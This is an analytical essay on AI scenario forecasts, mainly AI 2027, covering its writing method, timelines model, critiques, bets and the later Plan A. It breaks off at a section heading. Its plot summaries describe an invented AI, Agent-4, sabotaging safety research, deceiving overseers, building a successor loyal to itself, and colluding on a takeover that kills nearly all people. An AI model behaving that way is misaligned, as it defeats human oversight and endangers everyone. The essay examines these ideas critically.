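# The credibility of popular AI forecasts and narrative scenarios

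## What an AI scenario forecast is, and the main examples

An AI scenario forecast is a story, with dates, about how artificial intelligence will develop over the next few years, which its authors offer as their best guess. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows an invented company, starting with clumsy software assistants in 2025. In one of its two endings, almost everyone dies in 2030. A new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*, a news report on the group's next project.

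People disagree about whether stories like this are credible and whether they help the public. Both arguments depend on what the authors claim, and the main documents differ in this more than their similar appearance suggests.

### Forecasts, scenarios and dates

A forecast is a claim about the future that has a probability attached or can later be judged right or wrong. A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, with or without an estimate of how likely it is. A scenario forecast is a scenario that its authors offer as their best guess, with dates and quantities.

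To take an invented example, a forecaster might write: "There is a 10% chance that, before the end of 2029, a fault in an AI system will cut power to a European capital for more than 24 hours." A scenario writer might describe one such blackout: "At ten past six on 14 January 2029, the lights go out across Lisbon. The grid's new AI dispatcher has misread a frozen sensor as a surge, and the engineer who could have overruled it left in the autumn, when the operator closed the night desk. Power returns on the 16th."

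The forecast has a number and a deadline, so anyone can check on 1 January 2030 whether the event happened. The story describes what could cause a blackout and how it would unfold, but not how likely the writer thinks it is. The story is also harder to score. If Lisbon has no blackout but a different piece of software causes a two-day one in Vienna in March, the forecast has come true, but readers could disagree about whether the story has.

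A story has to give an event one date, so its author must choose between the mode and the median of a forecast. The mode is the single most likely date, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but she gives a 75% chance that the event will not happen by the end of that year, and her median falls in 2029. The median is later than the mode in this way when the event could happen much later than the most likely date but only a little earlier.

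### Two forerunners

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), the earliest of the main documents, began as a workshop exercise. It is a year-by-year history of the near future, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wanted a collection of such "vignettes" for its discussions of strategy. He wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and so on.

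In Kokotajlo's scenario, people in 2022 pay for chatbots that are fun and erratic. Hype peaks in 2023 and fades in 2024, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025, AI systems match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. By 2026, AI assistants do serious paid work, and the internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed trajectory that was clearly more plausible. He fully expected the world to diverge from his scenario quickly, and admitted that he had kept some passages he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He had planned to continue into 2027 and beyond, but stopped at 2026.

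*Situational Awareness* is a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. By extending trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, he concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person, was strikingly plausible by 2027. He expected automated researchers to then develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans, and the American government to take charge of the effort before the end of the decade. He wanted Washington to treat the technology as a matter of national security and the laboratories to guard their secrets from China. The series is a borderline example of a scenario forecast because it contains little story and mostly argues openly for its dates. It still influenced the genre, and Kokotajlo and colleagues link to its chapter on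 laboratory security in their account of early 2027.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI about a year after his 2021 post, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to the post. His co-authors on the sequel were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

The scenario begins in mid-2025, when companies sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer but often fail at them. OpenBrain, an invented American company, concentrates on models that speed up AI research itself. By early 2026, its Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI. China is short of chips and pools its researchers and computing power around an invented firm, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman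 programmer, and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. By September, it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. This accelerating process, in which AI systems improve their successors, is called an intelligence explosion. Agent-4 has not adopted the goals that OpenBrain tried to train into it, and Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

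In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Within months, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most of the senior figures in Washington. The American and Chinese systems direct a military build-up, then persuade their governments to agree to a peace treaty whose real terms only the two systems know. In mid-2030, their joint successor kills nearly all people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

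In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the isolated copies in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It then trains replacements that reason in plain English, which people can read, and absorbs most of its American rivals' computing power. In April 2028 it reaches superintelligence with a model that does what its makers intended. Poverty disappears, drones assist a bloodless coup in China, and people settle the solar system. A small circle of executives and officials controls the machines, an arrangement that Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, thought could fairly be called "technofeudalism". This is the hopeful ending, but the team attached a notice that it was not a recommendation.

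Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* forwards from the present, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, once according to the website and "many times" according to the PDF edition. They report that they were not trying to reach any particular ending. That is true of the race ending, which they finished first, but they added the slowdown branch because they also wanted to depict a better outcome. AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario admits that this branch was harder to write, since they were steering towards a good result from a difficult position. Only the bleak race ending came from the forward method alone, although the matching votes make the two endings look like equal alternatives.

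The team also drew on tabletop exercises, in which participants play the roles of companies and governments. The front page cites about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives different counts, with more than a dozen exercises that informed the scenario, over 30 versions of the exercise in all, and hundreds of people who reviewed the text. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

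The exercises start in April 2027 of the story, when a superhuman coder has been built and China already has its weights. The organisers chose that point because they consider it the last one in the story that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. Most sessions end in superintelligence, with the AI following human intentions in some and not in others. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions reach a third world war. Because every session assumes the superhuman coder exists, the exercises bear on how people might react to such a system but provide no evidence about when it will be built.

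The team wrote five research supplements to support the dates and quantities. These cover when a superhuman coder will arrive, how fast AI will progress after that, how much computing power there will be and who will hold it, how secure the laboratories will be, and what goals the AI systems might have. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff speed and revenue. Many of the story's numbers come from the supplements. For example, Agent-3's fourfold acceleration of research is an "uncertain best guess" from the takeoff supplement.

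Some footnotes contain forecasts that readers can check. One is that AI agents would score 65% in mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. OpenAI's Operator scored 38% when the forecast was made. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in an appendix that their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. Until then they were mostly extending straight lines. From 2027 AI begins to accelerate AI research, which they call inherently much less predictable, and they think that year's advances could come up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The events most readers will remember, the theft, the mutiny and the takeover, all happen after 2026.

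The year in the title of AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely for the intelligence explosion. Alexander explained at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, but they kept 2027 because it was still his mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, though most people would not understand that from the phrase "our best guess" on the front page. The team added a note about modes and medians to that page on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, and has since revised its dates.

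Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style, and his colleagues credit him with "the fun parts of the story" and themselves with the boring ones. He said he did not make the forecast or even do most of the writing, and he hoped his fame would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. This division of labour matters for judging the result, because the person who made the story readable did not make the estimates.

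AI Futures Project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario.

### Two documents of 2026

In February 2026 Citrini Research, which writes for investors, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional macroeconomic memo from June 2028 that looks back on a collapse. In Fortune's (2026) summary, AI has displaced large numbers of white-collar workers, the S&P 500 has fallen 38%, unemployment is 10.2% and the American economy is stuck in a deflationary spiral. The harm in this scenario comes from AI working as well as its backers hoped, and nobody loses control of an AI system.

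OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces the memo's preface, which calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo's stated aim was to model a possibility that few people had explored and to better prepare readers for "left tail risks", investors' term for unlikely and very bad outcomes. Despite its precise figures, the memo is a scenario and not a scenario forecast by the definitions above, but Wall Street still reacted to it within days.

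The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Kokotajlo and Larsen are among its six authors. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes the plan as a scenario in which the world makes a deal to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Axios reported that, under the main terms, the United States and China carry out a verified slowdown, several companies in several countries advance slowly, and laboratories disclose everything except their model weights.

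Kokotajlo presents Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress in their introduction to a podcast interview with him. The two titles are easy to misread side by side, because the 2027 in the first was a most likely year and the 2040 in the second is a target. The thirteen-year gap therefore does not measure a change in the group's forecast.

### Common features and older relatives

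Dates are the only feature all five documents share. Kokotajlo's 2021 post has a chapter for each year, while his team's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, goes month by month. Invented companies appear mainly in *AI 2027*, which uses them to avoid singling out a real firm; the 2021 post names OpenAI, Google and Facebook. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on charts, whereas those in *AI 2027* sit in the margin at the head of each chapter and show the state of the world at that date. Some footnotes in *AI 2027* cite real research, and others add fictional detail, such as how many of OpenBrain's staff work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend.

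Some scenarios also have a narrator who already knows how things turned out. Citrini's memo depends entirely on this device, since its supposed author is writing after the crash. *AI 2027* is told mostly in the present tense, but its narrator knows things no character could. After the committee in the race ending accepts some quick fixes to Agent-4, the narrator says, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work." At the end of 2027, the narrator says that month was, in retrospect, probably the last in which people could have kept control. A forecaster in 2025 could at most have given odds on either statement.

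Soldiers wrote about imagined futures as if they were history long before AI researchers did. George Chesney, a British army officer who wanted army reform, published "The Battle of Dorking" in *Blackwood's Magazine* in 1871, just after Prussia defeated France. In the story, an old volunteer tells his grandchildren how, fifty years earlier, a German-speaking army landed in England and beat its unprepared defenders in the Surrey hills. General Sir John Hackett, a retired NATO commander, wrote *The Third World War* (1978) with a group of fellow experts. It is an imagined history of a Soviet attack on Western Europe in August 1985. The West survives because it strengthened its conventional forces in the years before the attack, as Hackett was urging it to do.

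## The case for writing one detailed, dated future

Chesney and Hackett wrote their imaginary wars to win arguments about defence, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (Sun, 2025), that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers want to entertain or prove a point rather than describe reality correctly. He and his colleagues argue that writing out one future in full, with dates, produces claims that others can check and helps the writers notice things they would otherwise have missed.

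### Claims that others can check

When *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to show what that might look like. They complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and they chose to be as concrete as they could, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures.

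Kokotajlo gave Sun two examples of writing about AI's future that he thinks leaves out too much. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei on the benefits of powerful AI, has no dates and assumes that somebody has already solved alignment. A blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman went year by year to 2027, but Kokotajlo thought it said far too little about how to make the systems safe or who would control them. He wants optimists to give dates and also describe the difficult steps, in at least a tenth of the detail of *AI 2027*.

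Concrete claims can also draw more precise disagreement. The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team had underestimated how angry the public would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. In its round-up of reactions, the AI Futures Project stood by its forecast that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem when Gallup asks in 2027. Climate change had scored 1% the month before the round-up. Anyone can check the forecast when the poll comes out.

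Kokotajlo thinks experts rarely write scenarios partly because publishing a forecast exposes them to criticism. He believes dozens of people could have matched his 2021 post, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If more of them published, readers could later tell who had understood the field and who had only seemed to. He expected "a mess in 2027", with critics attacking whatever his own team had got wrong.

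Dated scenarios also help two people find where they disagree. In workshops that Kokotajlo described to Sun, participants wrote for three hours, then taped their scenarios to a wall in order of how fast things moved. Two writers might discover that their stories match for three years, until one has an intelligence explosion and the other has AI changing the economy gradually. They then know what to watch for and roughly when.

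A list of dated forecasts with probabilities would do all of this without a story. The argument for narrative depends on what people learn when they try to join the forecasts together.

### What the writers learn

While writing his 2021 post, Kokotajlo had to consider how chatbots would answer questions about their feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that customers would then demand more personality. He says he would not have thought about this without going year by year. Later, in an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to call for safety regulation.

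His favourite example came from a war game the team ran while preparing *AI 2027*. The players had their AI systems build reliable lie detectors. The American and Chinese governments could then agree to a treaty that neither would otherwise have trusted, because each could question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking it. The president also tested his own people for loyalty, and many failed, which was followed by a coup and a countercoup.

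These ideas are worth investigating, but they are not evidence that any of it will happen. The people who gained most were those who wrote the scenarios and played the games. One idea came from a scenario that Kokotajlo never published and another from a private game, so his examples are better support for writing scenarios than for publishing one to millions of readers.

The team's comparison with military war-gaming is similarly limited, because it doesn't support any particular date. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they set themselves "an impossible task". They compare predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, except that AI departs even further from past cases. They still think the attempt is valuable, just as it is valuable for the American military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. Even officers who don't expect the war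 in any particular year can learn from such a game that they have too few missiles or that an ally might hesitate.

### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project later proposed the same exercise as a test for policies. The team argues that anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The team considers failure to produce such a scenario a serious warning, but treats success as only a minimum standard. It compares the scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should require but which is not enough to win the contract.

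The team's own example is a pause in AI development, which it wanted the United States and China to agree to before either had built a superhuman coder. After signing, each country could gain a great deal by continuing in secret, and each would know that the other could too. Neither could rely on the deal unless it could see what the other's computers were doing, and much of the technology for that did not exist. The agreement was therefore much less likely to hold at the point where the team had placed it. The team went back and added an earlier crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. It says this also changed which policies it now prioritises.

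*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) follows the same reasoning through the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. The team estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. To test the plan against cheating, it assumes that China secretly uses the other 1.5% to train a dangerous military AI, and calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The signatories must get what they want from the deal before then, which is one reason the plan does not simply halt AI for fifty years.

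This is much more useful than just calling for a deal with China, because each answer raises the next difficulty. But the figures for hidden chips and for the decade come from the team's separate estimates, not from the story, and if those estimates are wrong, the plan's timetable is wrong too.

The test's outcome also depends on the background scenario. The AI Futures Project applies it to AI liability, the proposal to make developers pay for harm their systems cause. A liability law from 2026 would not settle OpenBrain's choice in *AI 2027* between keeping Agent-4 and losing its lead. The team accepts that liability could work if the main danger is malicious use and the authorities survive long enough to enforce the law. Someone who doubts the race in *AI 2027* therefore has little reason to accept the team's conclusion about liability.

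One reader objected in the comments that leaders often do not act in their country's interest, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. Kokotajlo replied that equilibrium is a "sanity check". A plan that works only if a major actor defies its incentives is less credible, but its author can still argue that the actor will do so. Plan A needs such an argument. Alexander explains that the authors chose to have America make only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

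Kokotajlo gave Alexander several reasons for publishing Plan A, and the one Alexander remembers most is that it should set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A. For this argument to work, Plan A has to be detailed enough to compare with other policies, but it doesn't have to be likely.

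### Prizes and bets

The team invited people to disagree and offered money for doing so, but its contest for rival scenarios disappointed Kokotajlo. It drew about 15 entries, and he thought most of them were poor. In one, life stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved peacefully to global governance.

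The team also asked sceptics to bet against it and confirmed two bets within weeks of publication. In one, Diego Basch bet that AI will not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The loser pays $100, and Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge. Because the stakes are equal, the bet makes sense for the team only if it thinks AI is more likely than not to reach the milestone by then.

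Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. If, as of April 2028, *AI 2027* has been as accurate as the post, he pays $800. Otherwise, he receives $100. The judges will come from a list that includes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the researcher Daniel Eth and the top three AI systems at that date.

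Kulveit's terms make sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning, so the team needs only an 11% chance to break even. Yet the colleague of Kokotajlo's who announced the bet wrote that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". The remark was playful, but taken literally it means that one member of the team gave *AI 2027* less than an 11% chance of matching its predecessor.

The team noticed that most of the other offers came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, and said it could "only bet on that one so many times before it gets boring". It asked instead for conditional bets about what would follow if the explosion happened. This weakens the accountability argument, because a long scenario contains hundreds of claims but much of its public test depends on when one event happens. If no explosion comes in those years, nobody will find out whether the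 team was right about the committee's choice or the treaty, since the situation will never have arisen.

### Whether a flawed forecast can still help

Some defenders of the scenario accept that its model has serious flaws but still think it improves decisions, because most people are doing too little about AI. Jonas Vollmer, the AI Futures Project's chief operating officer, sought funding for the team partly on these grounds, writing in *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team* that many influential people are "barely paying attention to AGI". Even people who work on the problem, he wrote, make foreseeable mistakes because they have no detailed picture of how it might unfold. For example, they underestimate how much a company could do with a powerful AI system that it uses internally but has not released.

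A flawed forecast could still help. Suppose a minister plans as if there were no chance of AI replacing most office work within ten years, when the true chance is 20%. She reads *AI 2027*, believes too much of it and raises her estimate to 35%. Her error has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 15. If she then pays a few officials to study the problem, she gets some protection, at little cost, against a risk she had ignored, which is a better bet than doing nothing.

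The argument fails if she overreacts by more than she had been underreacting. It is also weaker for decisions that depend on when AI arrives. A policy specialist who expects AGI in two years might try to influence the current administration at once, while one who expects it in thirty might spend a decade gaining expertise. No compromise serves both cases well, so a wrong date can lead the specialist into the wrong career as well as cause too much or too little concern.

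Readers who want to correct for the flaws need to know which parts of the story its authors are confident in, and the format doesn't show this. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem, noting that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so a scenario describes one path without giving probabilities. *AI 2027* has Vance winning the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was not at all confident Vance would even run. Kokotajlo called the probability of the literal scenario "extremely small" and said that some readers had thought the team was more confident than it was.

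A scenario that follows a single path also leaves out shocks that are individually unlikely. In the first rival scenario, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The *AI 2027* team replied that this could happen. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30% chance, none belongs in a best-guess story, but the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A reader who sees no delays in *AI 2027* could easily conclude that the team thought delays unlikely, when it thought them likely.

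The team's remedy is to put the uncertainty in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. These help readers who open them, but the problem returned with Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped to critique the drafts, found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. Ngo also advised removing the dates so that readers would focus on the details instead of the year 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thinks nobody can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have mocked their absence. The year in the title is nevertheless a less firm prediction than it appears. Alexander writes that the intelligence explosion follows soon after the 2040 handover of power to AI "just for narrative flow", and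 that if the AI systems ask to wait until 2100, people should let them.

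## The case that the story persuades where the evidence does not

Readers who cannot tell which parts of *AI 2027* its writers were sure of may judge it by how well it reads. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the AI industry's promises, thinks it convinces readers through narrative techniques, which the novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify, when it should rely on forecasting. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls it a work of fiction "crafted to look like science", with clickable graphs and citations, the kind of thing Michael Crichton liked to write. He mostly approves of the aim, which he takes to be frightening people into action, but he thinks the scenario speeds up the race it warns about.

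### How the techniques work

By March 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has Agent-3, its superhuman programmer. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the president and his advisers "have seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing" and "agree that AGI is likely imminent", where a reader might want to know how the company built Agent-3. Marcus objects that readers get the news second-hand, from politicians. A real briefing like that would be decent evidence, because a president's advisers can see things the public cannot, but these advisers and whatever they saw are invented. The story then moves quickly to what the White House will do.

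Marcus goes too far when he writes that the scenario offers no mechanism at all. A line he quotes describes Agent-3's main advance as a "higher-bandwidth thought process", called neuralese, which supplements the written notes that today's models reason with. The line gives the reader an idea of what neuralese would do, but not of how anyone would get it to work.

Marcus calls the passage on Agent-2 "literary indirection". In it, three huge data centres run copies of Agent-2 day and night to produce synthetic training data, which is data made by AI instead of people. Two more update the model, and "Agent-2 is getting smarter every day." The numbers and activity make that last claim feel explained, but nothing before it shows that more synthetic data makes a model smarter in general. Marcus accepts that such data helped with mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody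 can check a made-up answer about what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. This problem matters less for the next step of the story than he suggests, since OpenBrain mainly needs Agent-2 to be good at programming, but it matters a great deal once Agent-2's successors are advising governments.

He also notices that the language becomes more emotional as the story goes on. Early on, for example, training gives a model a basic personality and "drives", in quotation marks, such as a tendency to understand its task clearly. By 2035 in the race ending, human-like creatures sit in offices admiring everything because that "satisfies some of Agent-4's drives", and the word no longer has its own quotation marks. The team argues for this change from technical shorthand to real desires in its supplement on AI goals, but a reader of the story can miss that the change needs an argument.

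Any story about future inventions will have gaps like these, because someone who could fully describe an invention could probably build it. A reader's reasons for believing the dates therefore have to come from outside the story, though the gaps don't show that the dates are wrong. Marcus called the timelines supplement thoughtful, but thought it showed at most that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027. The supplement's summary table supports him. After allowing for factors outside their models, Eli Lifland gave a median date of 2030 for the superhuman coder, his co-author Nikola Jurkovic gave 2028, and the FutureSearch forecasters gave 2033, all later than in the story.

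Marcus was less convincing as a forecaster. He expected systems like Agent-1 to spend years as demonstrations that were "still being debugged". The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed, though the team is assessing its own forecast.

### A trend that reaches infinity

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does coding tasks thirty times as fast as a company's best human research engineer. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run thirty times as many agents at that speed as it has human research engineers.

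Their simpler method of dating this milestone extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, and about every 3.5 months from 2024, though the faster estimate used few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

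Lifland and Jurkovic then had to choose how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten working years and Jurkovic a month and a half. They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and Jurkovic gave it 50%. They gave 45% and 40% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both gave the remaining 10% to a curve that slows down.

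The superexponential curve has an odd property. Call the first doubling time D. The second doubling takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and so on, so that n doublings take

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 10D, so any number of doublings fits into that time. With D at 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, so a curve that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon in January 2029.

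| Doublings | Time horizon | Months taken, superexponential | Months taken, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 22.5 |
| 10 | about 1.5 working months | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | about 134,000 working years | 43 | 135 |
| Unlimited | infinite | 45 | never |

Lifland's threshold of ten working years is a little over 16 doublings away. The superexponential curve reaches it in about 37 months and the exponential one in about 73, so the choice of curve alone moves the date from spring 2028 to spring 2031. Neither figure includes the speedup the model adds once AI helps with AI research.

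### Whether the curve should bend upwards

The best-known critique of this model came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. One of titotal's main objections was that the superexponential curve had little support in the data or in theory. The team replied at length in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, much of which Lifland wrote in the first person.

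Lifland thinks an infinite time horizon is less absurd than it sounds. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on this scale. If a finite amount of computing power is enough to build such an AI, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

He also argues that long projects repeatedly use the same few skills, such as splitting the work into parts, noticing mistakes and revising the plan. A model that can already manage a 1,000-year project should therefore need to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks depends more on specialised knowledge, which transfers less well between tasks.

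These are reasons to expect growth to speed up eventually, but much weaker reasons to expect the speed-up to start at a time horizon of 15 minutes, and they don't favour 10% over any other figure. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard each doubling would be before he looked at the curve his estimates implied. They suggested that the model was too aggressive at short time horizons compared with long ones. He expected the speed-up to become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. He kept the same kind of curve because he found no better one that was as simple, but changed the median reduction per doubling from 10% to 8%. In the original model, that change alone would have moved the point at which the time horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56.

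The data could not settle the matter either. titotal suggested that the faster progress since 2024 might be a blip or a new steady rate. The team agreed that the speed-up was weak evidence and said it relied more on the conceptual arguments, but it still concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. titotal also drew several curves that roughly fitted METR's measurements, each with a plausible story. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder could arrive in less than a year, much later, or never. The team liked that part of the critique and wrote that it would have been "very at home on our own blog".

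Peter Johnson pointed out on Reddit that the model gives nearly the same answer wherever AI begins, because the limit of 10D does not depend on the starting level. Even a very weak system would reach AGI within a few years. Suppose the time horizon in April 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter. AI would reach the ten-year threshold more than 13 years later on an exponential curve, but only about 8 months later on the superexponential curve.

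AI Futures Project admitted in its round-up of reactions that it had implemented the trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" that does not work for arbitrary starting points. In the later reply, the team explained that anyone who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy the next doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. A model one doubling further back would begin with a doubling of 5 months instead of 4.5, and reach infinity 5 months later.

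This is a good answer to the sloth, but it also shows that once a forecaster has chosen the superexponential curve, the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. METR's data gave some guidance on the doubling time. But the team admitted that it had not spent much time comparing possible curves before publishing, so the reduction was close to a free choice.

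### Mistakes in the model

titotal's most damaging discovery was an error in the way the model handled AI's help with AI research. The model multiplies the pace of progress by a factor that rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5, on Lifland's median estimate, when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant to interpolate only the part above 1. Halfway along, the factor should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The code interpolated the whole factor, giving √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06, and so made research speed up far too early.

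titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. A few years before 2025 the factor fell below 1, as if researchers with AI tools had worked more slowly than researchers with none. The team accepted that it would have caught the bug if it had tried the same test before publishing.

Correcting the bug moved Lifland's median 9 months later. He had already moved it 18 months later in May 2025 after criticism from Johnson, mainly because the original model had not allowed properly for diminishing returns to research effort. Together, the two changes moved the median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

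The team considers revisions of this size normal in a young field, and a 30% chance would still be a good reason to prepare. But the large corrections all moved the predicted date later. There were only a few, so this could be chance. It could also be that the forecasters checked the model less carefully because its answer agreed with their story.

In its first response to Johnson, the team said that a second method, benchmarks and gaps, had influenced it more. This method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on those tasks, then added the months needed to overcome obstacles such as large codebases, high costs and the lack of outside feedback.

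Most of those months were guesses. The median estimates for working without feedback were 6 months from Lifland, 3 from Jurkovic and about 18 from FutureSearch. Lifland guessed three ranges, had an OpenAI model combine them, and kept the result because it "seems roughly right". He published this reasoning, so a critic can replace his 6 months with 18 and see how the total changes. That is an advantage over a bare prediction, but the total is still an estimate rather than a measurement.

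The first step was less clear. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would reach the target in 2026. But the simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster chose by judgement. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The supplement listed these ranges, but titotal thought readers would assume the fitted curve had gone into the model. The team agreed that it had not been fully clear and "basically" agreed that the RE-Bench section had no point. It blamed time pressure and removed the section from the next model.

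### The graph

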